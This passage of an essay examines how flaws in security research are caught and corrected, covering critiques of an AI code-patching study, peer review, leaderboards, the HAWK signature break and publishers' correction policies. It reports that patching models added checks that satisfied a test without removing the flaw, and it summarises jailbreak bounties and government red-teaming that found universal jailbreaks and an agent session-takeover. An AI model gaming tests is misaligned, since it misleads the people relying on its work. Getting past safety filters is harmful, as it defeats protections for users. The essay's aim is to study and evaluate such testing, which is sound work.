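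Elsewhere, Trail of Bits found that the graders were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. On Chrome, they passed many patches as clean although one function could still use memory that the program had already released. On ActiveMQ, a message-handling server, 8% of their verdicts penalised patches for a change in behaviour that a correct fix was supposed to make. ActiveMQ supplied about a sixth of the patches, so correcting those verdicts would raise the overall clean-fix rate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

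### Which way is the 26% wrong?

The formula for the success rate that a jailbreak judge reports works for these graders too. Sensitivity is another name for the true positive rate, here the share of truly clean fixes that the graders call clean. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or the share of all other patches that they correctly refuse to call clean. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

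$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

The published agreement rates do not fix either value, so the numbers that follow are purely hypothetical. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. An observed 26% then implies a true rate of

$$\frac{0.26+0.8-1}{0.8+0.8-1}=\frac{0.06}{0.6}=10\%$$

Most of the patches that the graders called clean would be bad ones. Now suppose that the graders recognise only 70% of the clean fixes but correctly reject 95% of the others. The true rate becomes

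$$\frac{0.26+0.95-1}{0.7+0.95-1}=\frac{0.21}{0.65}\approx 32\%$$

and the headline is too pessimistic.

An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the graders were too generous or too harsh. If graders and people disagreed about whether a fix was clean for 20% of the patches, the true rate of clean fixes could be as low as 6% if every error was too generous, or as high as 46% if every error was too harsh. The range is narrower for whether the original flaw was gone, because graders and people agreed on that 87.7% of the time. The graders found the flaw gone in 48.4% of patches. If the patches that people reviewed were typical, the true figure would be between about 36% and 61%, reaching either end only if all the errors ran in one direction.

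The formula also assumes that graders are equally reliable on every patch, which the Linux, Chrome and ActiveMQ results contradict. A sound correction would need separate error rates for each vulnerability.

### Wrong advice and no testing

Two of the nine prompts, which account for 22% of the data, told the model to apply the wrong fix. In one of the three modes, which accounts for 36% of the data, the model could not build or run the code. Trail of Bits argues that neither set of results belongs in an average that readers will take as the success rate of ordinary patching.

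The paper's abstract discloses that the prompts varied in correctness. 1Password defends this choice by saying that developers work under such constraints, including sometimes being misinformed about the cause of a flaw. That is a good reason to test the effect of bad advice, but it doesn't justify giving bad advice a weight of 22%, which reflects how many such prompts the lab wrote rather than how often developers are misled.

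How much did it matter? 1Password reports 15% clean fixes when the prompt gave wrong information about the cause or the repair. If that describes the two prompts, the other seven must have averaged about

$$\frac{26.0-\tfrac{2}{9}\times 15}{\tfrac{7}{9}}\approx 29\%$$

Removing the misleading prompts would therefore raise the headline figure by only three points. 1Password's post does not give clean-fix rates by mode, so the effect of the ban on testing cannot be calculated the same way.

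1Password reports that the models fixed 31% of cases with correct guidance, while Ottenheimer's flyingpenguin post gives 65.0%, falling to 15.2% with wrong guidance. For clean fixes, 31% is the figure to use, because 1Password states exactly what it measures and the figure fits the published average of 26%. Seven prompts at 31% and two at 15% would average about 27%, whereas seven at 65% and two at 15% would average more than twice the published figure. Ottenheimer writes only of a "fix rate", so the 65.0% may include patches that closed the hole but changed the program's behaviour, or it may come from a small part of the data. The evidence supports a fall from 31% to 15% with wrong guidance, which is large enough to matter to anyone who gives an agent an unchecked bug report.

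Trail of Bits also objects to the instructions. The lab told agents that received a working exploit to stop as soon as their patch defeated it, but graders then marked them on other routes to the same flaw. The study is therefore a fairer test of that instruction than of the models' abilities. The lab also ran the models only at their default reasoning effort, medium for ChatGPT and high for Claude, and did not try either model's highest setting.

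The choice of flaws probably affects the headline figure more than the misleading prompts do. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% on one vulnerability to 60% on another, and Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the six-flaw average at about nine percentage points. Even if the lab had picked the six at random from all complex flaws, a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from roughly 3% to 49%, and testing thousands of patches for the same six flaws can't narrow that interval much.

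### The 86% figure

Trail of Bits used the released data to look at more ordinary working conditions. It kept the attempts in which the agent could run code and had not been told to apply a wrong fix, and excluded those the lab had flagged for looking up the answer. Of the remaining 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the task. The total of 3,067 is plausible, since two modes and seven prompts make 3,360 attempts before the flagged ones are removed.

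Trail of Bits notes beside the 86% figure that blocking one exploit does not establish a complete repair. A complete repair must block the exploit, so 86% is best read as an upper bound on the share of complete repairs under those conditions. The true share may be far lower, as it was in PatchBench.

Trail of Bits has an interest in the dispute. It runs an initiative with OpenAI, the maker of one of the two models, to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the initiative's first week. 1Password's paper used one of the initiative's patches as a case study of what goes wrong. Trail of Bits was also the most recent former employer of all three of the paper's authors, according to Hussain's *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026). These connections do not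 make the 86% wrong, and anyone with the released data can repeat the count.

### Compared with whom?

The paper has no human baseline, as Ottenheimer points out. Nobody can say whether 26% is bad without knowing how often a competent programmer would cleanly fix the same six flaws on the first attempt.

Trail of Bits offers a partial answer from its consulting records. It checked the first fixes that clients submitted for 2,265 vulnerabilities between 2024 and 2026, and 283 of them (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. The clients' developers maintained the software, had detailed reports from the consultants, and knew that someone would check their work. The closest comparable figure in 1Password's study is the 51.5% of patches that left the flaw in place.

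The apparently enormous gap is between two groups that did different jobs. 1Password chose complex flaws, and some of its agents had bad advice or no way to test. The consultants' records cover whatever flaws turned up in 236 assessments, and may omit early failures that clients corrected after an informal conversation. Trail of Bits itself says that a direct comparison would require the same tasks and conditions.

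People and models made the same mistake in two cases where both attempted a repair. One was the kernel developers' off-by-one error, and the other was the paper's case study, a memory flaw in the web server freenginx. An agent working under a Trail of Bits engineer left one of three vulnerable paths open and introduced a new crash. The project's maintainer rejected that patch and wrote another, which closed all three paths but introduced the same crash. Trail of Bits accepts the paper's criticism of its patch. Two cases are too few to estimate a human error rate, but they show that the developers' own fix is not always a reliable standard for judging other patches.

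To get evidence from real projects, Trail of Bits followed 186 of its initiative's submissions that maintainers had merged or closed by 14 September. Maintainers merged 126, including 91 (about half of the 186) with no visible change to the security fix. They gave explicit technical grounds for only four of the rejections. Most of the other rejected submissions had been overtaken by other work or were declined for reasons such as policy or scope. A search through some 33,500 later code changes found at least ten functional bugs caused by the merged patches, but no exploitable vulnerability.

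These results are encouraging for agents that skilled engineers direct and check. They don't measure how well agents work alone, and Trail of Bits did much of the checking of its own work.

### Hussain's critique and the October revision

Suha Sabi Hussain, a security researcher who had also worked at Trail of Bits, was more concerned with the paper's standards than with its percentages. Hussain listed an arithmetic error, a diagram missing the asterisks its caption describes, and only 19 references, most of them to corporate blog posts. The paper claimed that very little earlier work existed on the subject, but omitted Meta's AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for the same task, and *Chasing Shadows*, the survey of common pitfalls in this kind of research. It also called comments from three people in the industry "peer review".

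The sparse references suggest that the lab had not looked hard for known ways such a study can fail, though they don't change the 26% figure. The wording about peer review is a more serious fault, because readers would take it to mean that a kind of check had taken place when it had not.

Hussain had seen the paper when it came out, discussed it with other researchers and dismissed it. Hussain reconsidered weeks later, after finding how far the figures had spread into news coverage and companies' plans. Other people then wrote to say that they had noticed the same problems and kept quiet, some for fear of a backlash. Hussain asked 1Password for a correction or a retraction.

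The criticism did not reach everyone. On 12 October, almost four weeks after Trail of Bits published, Bressers (2026) called the study "a breath of fresh air" when introducing an interview with Keith Hoodlet, one of the paper's authors, in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Hoodlet explained that the lab chose recent flaws to avoid contamination, which was a strength of the design that none of the three critics disputed.

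1Password updated its account on 26 October, 81 days after the release. The revised post has a new title that puts the quality of the information first and describes the vulnerabilities as complex and novel. 1Password explains near the top that the 26% includes prompts of mixed accuracy, and stresses that results varied widely between programs. The post doesn't name any of the critics, but in it 1Password concedes that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce" and suggests studying whether stronger checks would change the outcome.

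The post still has its original date and the 26.0% and 53.9% figures, and it does not list any changes. It does not mention the kernel error that the graders mostly missed, or how often the graders matched human review. A note beside the link to the paper says that Hoodlet is an author of the original 6 August version but not of the October updates, and 1Password gives no reason for this.

The revised post also gives a different starting hypothesis from the paper's. In the paper, Mierczuk and colleagues expected the models to fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time, and the observed 53.9% supports this. The post says they expected more than 67% of patches to be clean fixes, which the observed 26% refutes. The difference doesn't affect the data, but it changes whether the results look expected or surprising.

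### What the study still supports

The best short summary for practitioners is in the developers' guide from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. Wheeler gives the 26.0% with the condition that the repair had to be complex, and notes that news summaries often dropped that condition. The guide then lists the objections about wrong advice, banned testing and default settings, gives the 86%, and warns that this figure is much too high as a measure of repair. It leaves out the disagreement between graders and people, the kernel error, and Trail of Bits' partnership with OpenAI. Readers therefore get a fair idea of why the two numbers differ, but not of how uncertain the 26% is even under the study's own conditions.

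The 26% figure is not a reliable general success rate for AI patching, because it averages over six hard flaws and a mixture of good and bad working conditions, and it relies on unreliable grades. The study is better evidence that two leading models of mid-2026 often failed on difficult repairs. Even by the most favourable estimate from the human comparison, about four in ten patches left the original flaw in place under the lab's mixture of conditions.

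The findings about how patches fail are better supported than the averages. Models often closed the route that the known exploit used but missed another, and they added checks that satisfied a test without removing the cause. PatchBench found the same pattern in different software. The finding that wrong guidance does harm is also credible because the same graders marked both sides of the comparison, although the graders' errors affect the exact percentages.

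The practical advice has drawn little dispute. Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the lab tested, told 1Password that checks should run the patched program instead of only inspecting the code, and that experts should remain the final reviewers for now. Trail of Bits had engineers check its agents' patches before submitting them.

All 6,480 patches are public, including the 400 that the lab excluded, along with the software that produced and graded them. At the lab's average costs of $2.11 and $2.81 per attempt, generating and testing them again would cost about $16,000. Trail of Bits got a new result from the existing files within six weeks. Experts could also use the same 3,067 patches to estimate a clean-fix rate for agents with sound instructions and working tests, which would be more useful than either the 26% or the 86%. They could grade a random sample of 300. If the rate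 were near 30%, the sampling error would be about five points either way, though the estimate would apply only to these six flaws.

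## Which checks catch errors before anyone relies on a claim?

News coverage of 1Password's study began within two days of its release, while Trail of Bits' reanalysis took almost six weeks. Researchers can check a claim sooner in several ways, but most of these checks start only after a preprint is public.

### Peer review and artifact evaluation

Referees at a security conference usually take a few months to review a paper, and they can catch a missing comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. It is hard to say how often they do, because reviews and rejected drafts mostly stay private, while the errors they miss appear in published papers that anyone can check.

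The most direct evidence on whether peer review catches errors comes from medicine. Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of several manuscripts and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. In the first manuscript, the reviewers found fewer than three on average. In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees separately judge almost 900 submissions. The committees disagreed on about 23% of them, and each rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. This experiment measured consistency rather than errors caught, but if acceptance depends so much on who reviews a paper, it is weak evidence that the paper's numbers are correct.

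All 72 AI security papers surveyed by Evertz and colleagues had passed peer review, and so had Sabre, despite its impossible MNIST result. Longer papers are harder to review. Markku-Juhani Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, notes that some cryptography papers now run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers were not required to read.

Artifact evaluation checks some of what referees skip. After a conference accepts a paper, a separate committee, often made up of doctoral students and junior researchers, spends some weeks examining the paper's code and data. USENIX Security has offered this since 2020 and NDSS, another leading security conference, since 2024. Both award badges for artifacts that are publicly available, for artifacts that run, and for main results that the committee reproduced. In 2025 USENIX Security began requiring authors to share the artifacts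 of accepted papers or justify not doing so, but the badges for working code and reproduced results remained optional. NDSS introduced its evaluation as voluntary.

Olszewski and colleagues tested whether these committees had made a difference in machine learning security. They found no statistically significant increase in code availability after the conferences introduced the committees. Code that had been evaluated did work more often, but that may be because careful authors are more likely to volunteer. The 2025 rule is a sensible response to the first finding, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

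A badge shows that the code produces the published result, but that result can still be wrong. Sabre's own evaluation code contained the line that masked its gradient, so a committee that ran the code would probably have reproduced the error. The check also comes late, when the preprint may have been online for most of a year. Agents that rebuild an attack from its paper in half an hour could do some of this checking on the day a preprint appears.

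### Leaderboards, bounties and outside testers

The RobustBench leaderboard runs the same package of attacks, AutoAttack, on every image classifier that developers submit. This takes hours rather than months, and AutoAttack has already exposed large errors in published results. The rules exclude defenses that the package can't test reliably, such as those that behave randomly or whose gradients are mostly zero. RobustBench also accepts lower accuracy figures from stronger attacks, so a high rank can be corrected later. Its main weakness is that it covers only image classifiers and a few kinds of small change, and developers don't have to enter. Nobody seems to have measured whether it has stopped anyone from deploying a weak defense.

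Contests and bounties pay people to find what a standard attack misses. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on a bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. Anthropic then put a revised version online for a week, with eight questions. Four people got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000.

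The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different versions, and the earlier one blocked so many harmless requests that it was impractical to use. But a company that stopped after the bounty could have truthfully reported that 183 attackers had failed, and readers might have assumed this applied to the product they were getting. How much an unclaimed bounty shows depends on how hard people tried to win it, and the result applies only to the version they attacked.

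Outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models from leading developers, sometimes before release. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although the time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. There is some evidence that such tests lead to repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI credited AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, with finding two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

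These bodies depend on companies for access, and AISI has no power to block a release. Outsiders often see only a summary of the findings. The bodies test models and products, so they usually won't check a preprint about a new filter.

### How HAWK failed before anyone used it

Cryptographers also have to judge a defense before its future attackers have tried to break it. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer verify who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Its designers wanted it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. HAWK got through two rounds of review over two years and entered the third on 14 May 2026. NIST (2026) expected that round to last about two more years.

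On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

HAWK's designers had published a complete specification, and Bos, Bronchain and colleagues directed cryptanalysts, the people who try to break such schemes, to the section written for them. Everyone was therefore attacking the same scheme, and nobody could answer a successful attack by producing a component missing from the specification. In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026) used the specification to refute a different claim, that HAWK offers extra protection against people who register specially made keys. The refutation applies to HAWK "exactly as specified".

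The specification also said how hard HAWK should be to break. The secret key is a matrix B, and the public key is

$$Q=B^{*}B$$

where B* is B transposed, with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. An attacker who finds any matrix B′ that gives the same Q can forge signatures. This amounts to a search in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a great many dimensions, and the search gets exponentially harder as dimensions are added.

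The designers of HAWK-512 assumed that an attacker would have to find shortest vectors in blocks of 452 dimensions. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis found a symmetry that nobody had exploited. It allows an attacker to compute a smaller lattice from the public key alone, find its shortest vectors and use one of them to recover a working key. The hardest step then involves only 512/2 + 1 = 257 dimensions.

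The table gives the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key.

| Version | Before the attack | After the attack | Fall in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a small test version) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 37% |

Anthropic describes this as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is a fair account of how much larger the keys would have to be, but it overstates the fall in these estimates, which readers can check because the original figures were on record. The result mattered, even though 2^108 operations is far beyond any computer, because HAWK-512 no longer met NIST's security requirement. As *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) recounts, NIST required every candidate to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a standard cipher, which it put at 2^143 operations.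 HAWK-512 had exceeded that figure by a factor of 2^7 and now fell short by a factor of 2^35, or about 34 billion. Larger keys would restore the security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main selling point.

Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, asked cryptographers on NIST's behalf to attack the candidate schemes and look for errors in their proofs. The reward for a successful attack was mostly professional. A good attack on a well-known scheme can make a researcher's career, and one on the older McEliece family won a best-paper award in 2026, according to Saarinen. A research institute in the United Arab Emirates had also offered cash for breaking McEliece challenges, but that contest did not involve HAWK. Anthropic spent about $100,000 and 60 hours on HAWK and got a striking demonstration of its model.

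Finally, nobody was using HAWK yet, so withdrawing it disrupted nothing. Waiting to use a scheme protects people even when reviewers miss flaws, which they often do. Bernstein reports that attackers broke 20 of the 69 schemes in an earlier NIST competition during its first round. NIST advanced another scheme, SIKE, to the fourth round a few weeks before somebody broke it. Bernstein also points out that any process that drops schemes once they are publicly broken will look perfect at the moment of selection. A leaderboard likewise looks perfect on the day someone consults it.

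Human reviewers had identified the right place to look for HAWK's weakness during two years of review, but an AI model found it first. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close. A colleague who had worked on one of them thought it lacked only one modest step, and a person reached similar results later in the same week as the model. NIST had also warned that HAWK's security assumptions were relatively new and needed more study, according to a reply quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

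The same openness exposed a false alarm. On 25 June 2026, four researchers posted a preprint outlining a much faster attack on HAWK that relied on four unproven assumptions. They said explicitly that they weren't claiming to have broken it. Saarinen spent two days building the method with AI help and found that a crucial step succeeded 17 times in 2,467 trials on a toy version, and not once in 51 trials when the dimension doubled. He published his refutation ten days after the preprint, and the team accepted that one of the assumptions was wrong. Something similar had happened in 2024 with a claimed quantum attack on lattice cryptography. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, traces the failure to step nine of the argument and praises peer review, though the people who found the flaw were readers of a preprint, not journal referees.

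A break like the one against HAWK is also unusually easy to confirm. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic's other result that day was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, which nobody can run because it would still take about 2^89 operations. The model found that attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right. Most jailbreak results fall between these cases, because they take little computation to run but someone still has to judge the answers.

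### What AI defenses lack

Academic defenses often come with public code, but many commercial filters don't, and the models behind those filters change without notice. Critics may therefore be attacking different versions of a filter, whereas critics of HAWK were all attacking the same thing.

Defense papers almost never make a claim as definite as HAWK's. They report, for example, that a particular attack succeeded 2% of the time, but not how much work a successful attack would take. No mathematical theory exists for deriving that amount for a language model. Developers could still commit to something testable, for instance that an attacker who sees the model's outputs and gets 1,000 tries will succeed in no more than 5% of a stated set of scenarios.

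The rewards for breaking defenses are uneven. Breaking a dozen well-known defenses makes a good paper, but breaking an obscure one may bring a critic little except a dispute like the one over Sabre. NIST's competition directs attention to every candidate it is considering, and AI defenses have no equivalent.

The biggest difference is the waiting period, since a company can switch on a new filter the day it finishes training it. Copying NIST's timetable would be a mistake, because the models would be obsolete before the review ended and users would have no filter in the meantime, whereas people waiting for HAWK had other signature schemes. A company could instead switch the filter on immediately but not rely on it until paid attackers have had a few months to try to defeat it. Until then, it would keep the other restrictions in place, such as not letting an agent send e-mail without the user's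 approval. This would preserve most of the benefit of waiting with few drawbacks. No study has tested whether it would prevent incidents, so the case for it rests on analogy.

### Thousands of vulnerabilities and few details

All of these checks require material to inspect, which companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which companies use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. On 22 May, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

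On 8 June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the data looked "fishy". He thought the main problem was that Anthropic refused to release details and asked people to trust it. On the same day, Ottenheimer (2026) advised company boards not to rely on the model's claimed abilities, and compared the 23,019 reported vulnerabilities with 75 fixes.

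That is a fix rate of about 0.3%. Many of the reports could be false, or they could be real but still unverified, or already with maintainers who are too busy to respond. Anthropic's explanation is that people can't verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as AI now finds them. That is plausible, but readers can't tell from the totals alone whether it is right.

Schneier's complaint goes a little too far on two points. The refusal was not total, because Anthropic had published a ledger of its disclosures on 22 May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the ledger then went about three months without an update. Schneier also said it is untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, but missing evidence only leaves that claim unsupported. One of his readers, Chris Drake, replied that nobody could call the claim untrue without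 the data that Schneier had just complained of not having.

Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help criminals, so Anthropic was right to withhold them. Publishing statistics, such as the share of reports that describe real flaws, wouldn't help them. If outside reviewers draw 200 reports at random and find that 180 describe real flaws, the share among all the reports is 90%, give or take about four points. A company can also publish a cryptographic hash of each report, a short code it can later use to prove that the report existed on that date and hasn't changed since. A hash can't prove that the flaw is real, so it works best together with the random sample.

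### A secret weakness that two governments vouch for

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

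Disclosure is much riskier here than it was for HAWK. People already use the affected algorithms, and replacing them takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. A published method could expose everyone who takes longer.

The public has some outside confirmation. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying of a discovery about algorithms in current use that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said this on 3 December, two days before the companies' statement, and did not name the algorithms or the discoverers. The link to the companies' findings rests on their own claim that those findings prompted the US government's warning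 of 2 December, which the NCSC was discussing.

Whitehouse's statement makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or badly misunderstood their results. He has no product to sell, and an agency that employs cryptographers would be embarrassed if it vouched for a mistake. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how anyone had checked it, so the two governments may not have tested it independently. He also spoke of a single discovery, while the companies describe separate findings.

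Confirming that a weakness is real doesn't establish how urgent it is. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems have until the end of 2030. Both agencies say there is no immediate threat, and their advice is for different audiences, so they may not disagree. But an administrator deciding which advice to follow has no evidence on which to base the choice.

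Government review also can't replace many critics. An outsider with no official role refuted the June preprint on HAWK in ten days. If the secret findings misestimate the resources an attack would need, only the few people with access can catch the error, and they may have reasons not to talk. Christopher Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who know the findings had to promise secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. He also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had been exploiting them. There is no public evidence of that, but the possibility is a reason to want confirmation from someone whose job isn't codebreaking.

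Secrecy did little to keep people calm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Secrecy also didn't entirely hide the subject. One cryptographer studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, and Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was broken. Capable attackers can read these hints too. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will now rush the change without enough testing and take down important systems.

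Anthropic had handled an unrelated cryptographic discovery better a few days earlier. On 30 November it published four papers on the lattice mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, one of which described a new quantum attack. The proofs had been verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, but this did not establish what the attack meant in practice. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had seen the results in advance and said the attack would require far more than 2^1000 operations. Readers got the papers, the proofs and this outside assessment at about the same time.

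The group could do part of this for the secret findings by having some of its members study the methods in confidence and publish only which kinds of system are affected, roughly what an attack would cost, and how sure they are. It would need clearer rules first. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, counted 21 members from universities and industry but found no statement of how the group chooses cases, how it will publish its findings, or whether it has any formal authority. Stephen Weis, who announced the group, works at Anthropic and co-wrote the HAWK attack, though he says the group is independent of the company.

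How much checking a secret claim needs depends on what people are asked to do about it. Governments were already telling organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography because of quantum computers, so an organisation that speeds up its plans loses fairly little if the new findings are weaker than the warnings suggest. A board that buys access to a model because of an unverifiable count of vulnerabilities has no such separate reason for its decision. The case for secrecy also weakens as organisations replace the old algorithms, and the companies could have named a date or a stage of the migration at which they would publish their methods, but their statement includes neither.

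## What happens to the published record once an error is known?

Finding an error in a public preprint does little good unless the preprint changes and the people who used it hear about it. The table compares the usual forms of correction, none of which normally includes notifying people who have already cited the work.

| Form of correction | Who can start it | What a reader finds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
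| New version on arXiv | The authors | The new text, with links to the old versions |
| Withdrawal on arXiv | Usually the authors | A reason instead of a file, with links to the old versions |
| Retraction by a publisher | Anyone can ask, but the publisher decides | The paper with a retraction notice |
| Removal by a publisher | Anyone can ask, but the publisher decides | A notice, or sometimes nothing |
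| Working paper taken off a website | The institution | Whatever the institution puts in its place |
| Dated note on a benchmark's page | Whoever runs the benchmark | The note beside the corrected figures |

### arXiv keeps every version

Authors who find an error can correct the text or append a list of errata, according to arXiv's *Submission Version Availability*. Either way they create a new version, which visitors then see by default. Someone who saved an earlier PDF won't know it has changed unless they check the paper's page again. Subscribers to arXiv's daily mailings may notice a revision, but the mailings leave out anything after version 5, according to *To replace an article*.

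After an author withdraws a paper from arXiv, the full text of earlier versions stays available, on pages with a banner about the withdrawal. Under the rules in *Withdrawing an article*, the author has to give a specific reason, which arXiv displays publicly. arXiv doesn't accept an update to the paper or its publication in a journal as a reason.

bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, does more to warn readers. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), it stamps a "Withdrawn" watermark on the PDFs of all earlier versions. Since August 2023 it has also put the word at the start of the title, so people see it in search results and other indexes. arXiv's instructions mention neither measure, so an old PDF of a withdrawn security paper may look like any other paper.

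Keeping the old text helps critics show exactly what the authors first claimed. 1Password revised its post but kept the original date and listed no changes, so readers have no record of what it first said.

For their WithdrarXiv dataset, Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers with the authors' comments, and sorted the reasons for withdrawal into ten categories. Withdrawal isn't always final. One team withdrew version 3 of its paper and later version 5, so it had evidently put the paper back up in between.

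An outsider can't do any of this to someone else's paper, but they can post a comment as a separate paper, and the criticised authors can post a reply. arXiv then expects both sides to continue by revising those two documents. Its rules on versions don't mention a link from the original paper to the comment, so a reader who finds only the original may never learn of the dispute.

### Conference papers are harder to correct

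In 2018 the engineering society IEEE published a conference paper by Steve Haroz and Robert Kosara on threats to the validity of data visualisation studies. A colleague then noticed two mistakes. The paper misdescribed what a 5% false positive rate means, and it printed p-values "between 0.1 and 0.5" instead of between 0.01 and 0.05. According to Haroz (2020), in *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections*, IEEE replied that it had no mechanism for correcting conference papers, because each conference is a separate publication with no later issue to carry a notice. It suggested submitting a corrected paper elsewhere. Haroz pointed out that IEEE's own rules require such a paper to contain substantial new material, and two small fixes don't meet that requirement. He and Kosara now ask people to cite a corrected copy on another website.

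IEEE also publishes the proceedings of IEEE S&P, where the Sabre paper appeared. Under its March 2024 operations manual, staff may fix problems such as missing text or an incorrect figure and add a note for readers, but they may not make changes that alter the author's original intent (IEEE, 2024). IEEE tells its journal editors to publish corrections. It also allows retraction of any paper, including conference papers, if readers can't rely on the findings, even if the error was honest. A moderate error in a conference paper, such as a 60% success rate reported as 90%, seems to have no proper remedy.

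The computing society ACM, which publishes another of the four leading security conferences, has more ways to record corrections. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* provides for a corrigendum, a note giving the reasons for a change, when authors break a rule through a correctable mistake. ACM also puts a Crossmark button on its papers, which links to any errata or retraction. Readers have to click the button to see these notices, though, and they have little reason to do so when reading a saved PDF.

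USENIX issues errata slips for its proceedings. *Errata Slip 3* corrects the introduction to the 2017 security proceedings, in which the program chairs gave the number of submissions as 572 instead of 522 and the acceptance rate as 15% instead of 16.3%. Under a policy from USENIX (2025), misspelled author names reported late get only an errata slip. USENIX does not appear to publish a general rule on retracting papers.

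Publishers seem to rarely retract papers for honest experimental errors. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions from the database of Retraction Watch, a website that tracks them. ACM accounted for 354, the first in 2020. It cited compromised peer review for 348 of them, nearly all from two conference proceedings that it retracted together in 2021. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". It also keeps a private archive of papers it has removed, and outsiders can't see which papers are in it or why.

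IEEE had 10,094 retractions, most often for misconduct, but 9,526 of its notices gave little or no information about the cause. Its median delay was 41 days, the shortest of the ten publishers. Oppenlaender reasonably takes this as proof that a publisher can retract papers quickly and in bulk. But removing fraudulent papers differs from deciding whether an attack on a defense was a fair test, so the 41-day median is a poor guide to how long such a decision would take.

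Complaints to publishers are mostly about misconduct too. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new claims in the 2025 financial year, of which 62 concerned authorship or plagiarism and three concerned falsification or other research misconduct. Using a lenient judge or a weak attack breaks no rule of publishing ethics, so an ethics complaint is not the way to challenge either.

### Working papers and benchmark pages

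Institutions can choose how to handle their own working papers. MIT Sloan replaced its ransomware paper with a note that an update was coming. SSRN, a large working-paper server owned by the publisher Elsevier, has a written rule for papers whose published version is retracted by a journal. Under the *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*, it may take down the working paper's text and abstract and leave a notice that links to the journal's. Removing the text stops new readers from relying on the paper, but it also makes it harder to check what the paper claimed.

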